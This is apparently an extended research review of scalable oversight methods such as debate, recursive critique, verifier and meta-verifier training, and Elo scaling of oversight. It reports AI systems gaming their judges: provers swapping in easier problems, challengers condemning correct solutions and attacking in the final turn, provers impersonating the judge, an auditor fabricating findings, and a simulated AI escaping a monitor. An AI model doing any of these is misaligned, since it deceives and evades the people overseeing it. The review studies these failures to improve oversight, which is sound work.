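*OS-Themis* (2026) argues that critics for agents that operate graphical interfaces should lean towards being strict. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. A lenient critic that passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures rewards 95 successes and 180 failures. A strict critic that passes 80% of successes and 5% of failures rewards 80 successes and 45 failures. With the strict critic, the agent learns from fewer successes, but most of the behaviour it is rewarded for is correct. But if the critic is too strict, the agent rarely gets a reward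 and learns slowly.

Further levels can help people too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave people school mathematics questions. People working alone got 66% right. Those who first read two others' answers got 82.5%, and those who also read two critiques of those answers got 90.6%. The last setup takes about as much work as five separate answers, and a majority vote among five people would have got 82%, so the structure itself added about 9 percentage points.

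On harder questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time. With criticism from a 72-billion-parameter model, their accuracy was 69%, 70% and then 66% as the number of levels increased. The last drop was only three questions out of 64, but there is no sign that adding more levels keeps helping.

### Who has a reason to mislead?

The prover always has a reason to mislead, because it gains from a high rating whether or not its proof deserves one. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly and presented a proof of the easier version as a proof of the original. Such a proof can be correct, so a critic that checks only the steps will pass it.

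Whether a helper has reason to lie depends on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded whenever the person rejects the plan, an invented flaw works as well as a real one, provided the person believes it. Debate training has the same problem. If people rate the helper's reports by how useful they seem, a plausible report is rewarded as much as a true one. If the helper's reward rises with the prover's, it gains by keeping quiet about flaws. Leike and colleagues allow for training all the agents together, and even for making them copies of one model, so a designer would have to keep their rewards separate.

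A helper may also leave out flaws without intending to deceive. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. The results suggest that models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms, and this gap did not clearly close as models grew.

People check each helper with help from the helpers trained before it. They check the first helpers unaided, so the training of all later helpers depends on those ratings. In the social science example, suppose the helper learns not to report fishing for results. People then give high ratings to papers that rely on fishing, the next reward model learns to do the same, and the author learns to fish. When the author later helps to rate research programmes, it may not report fishing as a fault either.

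### How errors compound

Suppose each level is right 95% of the time, errors at different levels are independent, and a single error spoils the final verdict. After five levels, the verdict is reliable with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

After ten levels, reliability falls to 60%. To keep 95% reliability over five levels, each level would need to be correct about 99% of the time. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate like this or groups of agents could correct them.

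If three helpers at each level made independent errors, a majority vote would make each level right 99.3% of the time, and five levels would all be right 96% of the time. The vote can't correct mistakes that all three helpers share.

If all five levels failed on exactly the same questions, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time, compared with 77% if their errors were independent. But no level would ever catch another's mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

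AI models do seem to share many errors:

- Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers without seeing the solutions. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports more overlap between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.
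- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

Making the helper a copy of the prover gives it all the prover's knowledge, but also the same blind spots.

Wen and colleagues measured how errors pass to higher levels of criticism when a model criticises its own work. When both answers that the critic read were wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model found it 13.6% of the time. At the third level of criticism, the figures were 1.3% and 2.7%. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but they usually failed even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

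### Checking the critic

*DeepSeekMath-V2* deals directly with the problem of invented faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a mark: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first the verifier's reward, provided it used the right format, was

1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|

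Suppose an expert scores a proof 0 because step 7 is wrong. A verifier that also scores it 0 but reports an error in step 3, which is correct, still gets the full reward because the formula doesn't take into account whether the reported errors are real.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the verifier's reviews, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's mark for the proof. Checking a review is easier than looking for faults from scratch, because the review already names the steps to examine. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a review that reports a fault in the wrong step can receive no reward.

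The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still graded proofs as accurately as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write reviews that the meta-verifier scores highly.

The prover also had to review its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's mark for the proof plus up to 0.24 for an accurate self-review. Leaving out half marks, and assuming that the self-review is otherwise good, the possible rewards are:

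| Verifier's mark | Prover calls its proof correct | Prover calls its proof wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

If a prover knows its proof is wrong, admitting this raises its expected score only when the verifier is more than 50% likely to reject the proof. Changing the weights doesn't move this threshold, because the proof earns the same mark whatever the prover says about it. The scheme therefore rewards the prover for predicting the verifier's mark, which encourages honesty only when the verifier is usually right.

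Humans did less work as training went on. To label a new proof, the system generated many reviews and had the meta-verifier check each reported fault several times. If a majority of these checks upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If no fault was upheld, it got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

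Computation replaced human work. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked the final proofs.

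If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 checks would miss it about 0.1% of the time. But the same model wrote the proofs and did all the checking, so a flaw it can't recognize could pass every time.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers against expert reviews of 888 model-written proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with sound reasons. Across 11 model configurations, requiring sound reasons lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as notation or customary omissions.

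Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier. Rewarding it for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. This supports the DeepSeek design, but the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

When the answer is known, a designer can check criticism by its results. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that keeps a weak model's criticism only if it leads a stronger model to a correct answer and passes a relevance check. This method can't work on open problems because nobody knows the answer.

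*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes running a system on such a problem, with three different models as verifiers. One approved three claimed solutions that another rejected, so using different models helped. But in 10 of the 12 attempts that reached the verifiers, one verifier returned an error or an unreadable reply. The system required unanimity and counted this as a rejection, so even a correct proof would have failed in those attempts.

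Nobody checked what the critics wrote. The system saved statements that looked useful in a shared library, and 24 of the 93 it added came from critiques of rejected proofs. Some were true only under an assumption that the critic was refuting, but the system stored them as established results. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did harm.

### Is honesty an equilibrium?

Leike and colleagues offer an analogy with logic but do not prove that honesty is an equilibrium. In the two-agent game, honest play would be optimal if the critic always found the worst flaw and the person always judged it correctly, because sound plans would then pass and flawed ones would fail. In actual training, reward models only approximate human ratings, and agents may not find the best move. Leike and colleagues describe a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for deep learning.

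The paper on recursive reward modelling outlines a possible argument by induction. If people can align the first agent with their intentions, and each aligned agent helps them align the next, every agent in the chain will be aligned. The argument requires a limit on how much error builds up from one level to the next, and the paper doesn't show that such a limit exists.

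## Do models trained in these games learn to be honest?

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, training may not lead to it. Models in these games are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the ones that earn more reward become more likely. Each adjustment suits the model's current opponent and judge, rather than being part of a search for an equilibrium.

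In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Suppose two players instead keep switching to whatever beats the other's current habit. One plays rock, so the other learns to play paper, then the first learns to play scissors, and so on. In the long run, each move comes up a third of the time, so average play matches the equilibrium although neither player ever follows it. A developer normally releases the latest version of a model, which could come from any point in this cycle.

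### What learning theory promises

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game in which every possible text is a move. It measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned over all the games so far by always playing the single best move. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

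With N possible texts and T games, their method keeps total regret to the order of √(T ln N). If N is 2^1000, or about 10^301, average regret falls to 0.01 after about 7 million games, ignoring a constant factor. The number of games needed is manageable because it grows with the logarithm of N.

However, the method assumes that a player can add random noise to the payoffs and then instantly find the best of all 10^301 texts. A language model can only approximate this. Chen and colleagues tried adding noise in debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions, without training the model. The judge chose the right answer more often when they added noise to both the scores and the choice of words (p = 0.045, one-sided test). The evidence is weak because they tried three kinds of noise and only this one had a significant effect.

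The game also stops being zero-sum once the players' effort counts, and low regret then leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) shows how to reach a stronger one if a small, unknown set of moves always earns more than the rest. Its example of such a set is grammatical sentences, which would include fluent lies, so the result is more about learning to debate coherently than honestly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that both papers assume the equilibrium answer is correct.

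### A challenger that condemns everything

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that a judge answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Accuracy did not improve when models trained for consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer with no opponent. But the experiment assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it couldn't show whether models learn to choose honest answers.

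Two experiments in 2026 let the prover choose which solution to propose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compare their own experiment with a smaller one, which used copies of Qwen3-30B as prover and challenger and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as judge. The smaller experiment took its questions from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The prover proposed a solution, the challenger criticised it, and the judge ruled on the solution. In a longer version, the prover replied to the criticism and the challenger then had the last word.

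The researchers compared both versions with consultancy and with training that rewarded the prover for matching the true answer. Proposal accuracy, the share of the prover's answers that are correct, rose in every case. Debate's accuracy was between those of consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers expected. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

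The weaker judge's rulings got worse, most sharply in the longer debates after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The challenger had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to say at first that a proposal looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the prover could no longer reply.

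The prover could still improve because its training compared each proposal's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose half of its proposals are correct. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Later, it accepts only 30% and 10%. The judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, but a correct proposal is three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers. However, the difference in reward has shrunk, and it would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

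The researchers blamed two rules. The challenger gains whenever the judge rejects a proposal but gets nothing for admitting that one is correct, and it speaks last. They suggested penalizing the challenger heavily if the prover can show that a criticism is unfounded, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They hadn't tested either change and didn't know whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones. The penalty also requires the judge to recognize that a criticism is unfounded, even though the same judge has just believed it.

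*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) offers another possible repair. Rosu and Wang trained an AI auditor to look for hidden behaviours in other models. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and included models with no hidden behaviours. When such models made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. Debate training could include sound proposals in the same way, but somebody would have to know that they were sound.

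The comparison between debate and consultancy used only one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. The evidence about the challenger is somewhat stronger because the same behaviour appeared with both judges, though more slowly with the better one.

### A larger run with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both prover and challenger on harder problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they didn't train. It voted eight times on each solution, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the prover, the prover received 0.75 and the challenger 0.25. The challenger could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

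Under consultancy, the prover learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure in models trained against their own verdicts.

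With a challenger in the game, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between consultancy and training on true answers, but that gain is only two percentage points. The statistical analysis also overstates its certainty, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs stayed near their peak performance, which matters more in practice because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of their data trained the prover's solutions.

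Kenton and colleagues suggest why training so readily produces tricks. A judge's weakness may be much the same for every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem, so a trick that works on one problem is likely to work on others.

Rewards also overrode instructions. In one test, the researchers told the prover to give wrong answers, and at first it did, although it sometimes gave itself away by mentioning the instruction. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The challenger, by contrast, was told to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a challenger told to attack.

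In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the challenger may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the prover's first answer, so they want that answer to be honest and mostly don't mind what the challenger writes. But one model learned both roles, so the model they keep has also practised misleading a judge. The accuracy figures measure only whether final answers are correct, so they can't show whether that practice affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

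Without the word limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer criticisms, won almost every debate and caused the prover's accuracy to collapse. So the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces a challenger that exploits the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But a 150-word limit can also prevent the challenger from explaining a subtle mistake.

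The challenger was better at telling whether a solution was right than at convincing the judge. In a separate test, the researchers gave it true labels and rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

Letting the prover reply brought no benefit in early tests with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, and the challenger began to invent quotations from the prover's solution. With this weaker judge, letting the prover reply made the judge more reliable and raised the prover's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the standard judge.

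Kenton and colleagues also looked for circular play by matching each version of a player against slightly earlier and later opponents. Both sides improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycles. Because the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, the test could have missed slower cycles.

### Is it worth improving the challenger?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the benefit of having a challenger from the benefit of making it better. Instead of training models, the group generated many responses and selected those that scored best with a judge. Each question went through three steps, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

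1. Write 50 solutions.
2. Write 50 criticisms of each solution.
3. Write 20 replies to each criticism.

This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 a question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, for another $3. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. The group chose questions that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time.

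The calculation is nested. In the version without replies, it first works out which criticisms of each solution the challenger would choose, and then which solution the prover would choose given those criticisms. In best-of-10 selection, a player draws ten responses and keeps the one with the best score for its side. A made-up example with two solutions and three criticisms of each shows why a better challenger may not change the result:

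| | Judge's score without criticism | Scores after each criticism | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without criticism, the prover scores highest by choosing the wrong solution, but ordinary criticism makes the correct one score higher. Selecting the most damaging criticism widens the gap but doesn't change which solution the prover chooses.

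In the group's experiments, selecting solutions to the programming questions by the judge's score alone raised the prover's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary challenger had the opposite effects. Selecting the challenger's strongest criticisms made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of task.

Replies from the prover raised accuracy on the programming questions and the puzzles, and helped more than giving the prover extra room to think. On the Lean proofs, replies lowered accuracy, and extra thinking worked better than debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise found that, without training, most of the benefit came from the challenger's first message.

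A stronger criticism did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually by providing a numerical counterexample. In one example the group published, the task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. The prover had guessed a formula from a single example. For a network of a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One criticism included a calculation that also gave 6, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another included a calculation that gave 4 and a statement that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

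The second criticism was right that the formula was wrong, but its own number was wrong too. The walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other, for a total of 5. Selecting criticisms by their effect on the judge therefore rewarded a mistaken calculation. If the formula had been correct, an equally confident miscalculation might have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

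On these questions, searching for the most damaging criticism seems to have been unnecessary. This doesn't show that one criticism is enough, because the study scored its ordinary challenger by averaging over all 50 criticisms of a solution. In a follow-up analysis, averaging over more criticisms had a large effect, while picking the harshest had little effect in most settings. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest gain from a better challenger.

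Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early experiments that challengers that didn't train alongside the prover did no better than consultancy. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment selected from a fixed pool of solutions to each question, so the prover couldn't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. In a long training run it can, and a challenger that never changes may keep falling for the same trick. Training the challenger may therefore become necessary only later in a run. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better challenger might start to matter once the prover has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

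### Small models and prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the challenger's accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. The larger models did little better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the challenger gave every sub-claim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

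Their setup differed from the protocol in several ways:

- Larger language models took the place of the human judge and labelled the sub-claims as true or false. In the protocol, a person judges only the final small claim.
- The challenger learned directly from these labels by minimising the squared error of its probabilities. In the protocol, it gains what the prover loses.
- The prover's reward also came from the labels. It encouraged correct final answers as well as finding errors in the challenger's estimates, whereas the protocol has no known correct answers to reward.
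- Nothing ensured that the sub-claims settled the claim above them, and they often drifted off the subject.
- The debates were shallow, and none of them tested a deliberately hidden flaw.

Every sub-claim was labelled, which should have made learning easier than in the real game, so the failure is more discouraging. But the labels were unreliable, and players learn little from sub-claims that are irrelevant to the question.

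Guan and Hou don't consider their result a refutation of the theory. The theorem assumes a challenger that responds nearly as well as it can, stable arguments and a reliable judge, and their experiment had none of these. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. That is hard to establish from three small models, especially since Guan and Hou also list model size and limited computing power among the likely causes. The prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show what a prover that did learn would do.

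One proposal is to train the challenger alone until its probabilities are accurate, then train the prover against that fixed challenger, and then train both together. Tests of hidden flaws would come last.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Players in training don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues build their theory around this uncertainty and count how often the prover gives a wrong answer. In each round, the players see a new question, debate it and learn only the judge's verdict.

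In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the prover can use one of two arguments. If it uses the strong argument, the judge finds the true answer whatever the challenger replies. If it uses the weak one, the judge adopts whichever answer the challenger names. The prover doesn't know which answer is true or which argument is strong. It picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it while winning and tries another after losing.

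If the challenger always disagrees, the prover wins only with the true answer and the strong argument, a combination it finds after 1.5 losses on average. If the challenger always agrees, a prover that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument wins and never changes. The prover starts this way a quarter of the time, so over 1,000 rounds it gives at least 250 wrong answers on average.

The agreeable challenger looks no worse than any other when they are compared only by worst-case losses, because every challenger loses every round against a prover that always combines the true answer with the strong argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring the challenger by regret, which they define as counting only losses in rounds it could have won. This gives the challenger a reason to contest weak arguments without penalising it for failing to refute an irrefutable one.

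Even with this scoring, competing players can learn less than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which two competing players may be wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating players make at most one mistake. They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating players share the goal of giving correct answers, which debate training is supposed to instil.

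Each wrong ruling by the judge can lead to several mistakes by the players. Suppose the best cooperating players would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge rules wrongly k times. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, the number is roughly k plus smaller terms. With d = 10 and k = 100, the players could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, while the ordinary learner would make fewer than 200.

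These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. In the experiment with Qwen3-30B, the judge eventually rejected many correct proposals, but the prover still improved because correct answers remained more likely to win than wrong ones.

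## Which protocols help a weaker judge most when a participant lies?

Training can reward honesty only if the judge's rulings favour it, and a user who acts on a single verdict depends on the judge even more directly. Many experiments therefore skip training and measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. Researchers usually give the judge one true and one false answer and assign a debater to each, so that one debater has to defend a falsehood.

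The usual baseline is again consultancy, with a single expert and no opponent, though the judge can often ask questions. Researchers typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of an AI model has the same structure, because one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

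A model in ordinary use is usually right more than half the time. If it were right on 80% of questions, a user who believed every answer would also score 80% but catch none of its mistakes. The right measure of how well a protocol works against a liar is therefore the judge's accuracy on the questions where the participant is wrong.

### Can the judge see the evidence?

Results also depend heavily on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In many experiments, the debaters can read a story and the judge can't, so a debater can help the judge a great deal just by quoting the decisive sentence. These experiments provide little evidence about cases where the judge has all the information but can't understand it, such as a code reviewer who has every line of a program but can't follow it.

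*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. It recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a significant difference.

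Judges did well with GPT-4 as a consultant partly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it defended one, but 60% when a person did. So consultancy got worse as the experts became more skilled, while debate got better.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but had models write 16 drafts of each argument and keep the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. GPT-4-Turbo as the judge was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same conditions. Picking more persuasive arguments raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

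*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, three of which involved a text hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only on the tasks with hidden text, and there judges did better still when they could read the text. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone.

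In other cases, when the stronger model defended the answer it believed, judges were about as likely to agree with a wrong consultant as with a right one. Adding an opponent helped judges catch far more wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones.

These early studies disagree mostly because the models differed in how well they argued and the judges differed in what they could see. GPT-4 in 2023 often repeated quotes it had already given, while selecting among drafts produced stronger debaters. Debate lost much of its benefit when no text was hidden from the judge.

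### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model, the prover, proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the challenger, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged the solution. Nobody told the prover to lie, but it solved only 60% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the set, so it often defended a wrong answer it had chosen itself.

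Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything scores 74% on accuracy but only about 42% on macro-F1.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairs of models:

| Prover and challenger | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
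| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

When the judge had simpler instructions, consultancy worked better, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before.

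The challenger's advantage over a judge who sees only the answer helps explain the split. In the successful pairs, the challenger was better than that judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge who read the criticism came within three points of the challenger's score. In the other two pairs, the challenger had no real advantage, so its opinion didn't help the judge.

The criticism also made the weakest judges less careful. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution independently. The three successful judges still did so when there was a challenger. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of the samples without a challenger but in 16% to 31% of those with one, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

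Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. The challengers in this experiment were mostly sincere. A lying challenger, like those that learned during training to condemn every solution, could badly mislead a judge that follows it so closely.

### Do people and models respond to debate in the same way?

People and models often start with wrong beliefs, which a debate has to overcome. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, using 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 by models on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended a true statement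 and another defended a false one, over three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

Debate significantly raised people's accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards. In another test, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that the correction may carry over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

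The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 were right at first and 53 at the end, but if all 92 had answered by tossing coins, they would have had about a 9% chance of getting at least 53 right. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that debate moves people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that they end up well informed.

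Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy.

Models gave mixed results:

- GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates, which was not quite significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, which was.
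- Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates.

When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, to hold the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. With the same instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how strictly each model follows instructions, since the researchers also told the judges that they could change their minds.

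People aren't necessarily better judges than models. When no false beliefs were planted, the five larger models finished with accuracies between 79% and 96%, compared with 57.6% for people, probably because the models had seen the relevant facts in training. On the hidden stories used by Khan and colleagues, where such knowledge was little help, people were more accurate than models under every protocol.

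A developer who wants to replace human judges with models has to test the particular model on questions it can't answer from memory. An experiment with model judges also can't show that a protocol will work for people, or vice versa. The model judges in Carro and colleagues' study were either close to the debaters in ability or very small, so the results don't show how a capable but clearly weaker judge would do.

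### How does success change as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will work when the overseer falls further behind. They set models against each other in four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
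- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- **Wargames:** a simulated AI system tries to escape from a monitor.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent succeeds half the time, and one that is 400 points behind succeeds one time in 11. The researchers also used each model's general rating, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, to estimate how much general ability improves play in each role. In Debate, better models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the auditor, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked, though their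 faults were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which each trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. In one example, the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, a point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the target system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. In one step, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two equal steps, each contest is even, so the chance that both succeed is 25%. With four, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and the chance that all four succeed is 33%. Using five steps would slightly lower the overall chance of success.

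Using the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate the following success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% means it gives almost no help at this rating gap, because a judge who tosses a coin between two debaters is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher rate doesn't show that it works better. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of the tested models ran only from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points.

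### When the wrong side is sincere

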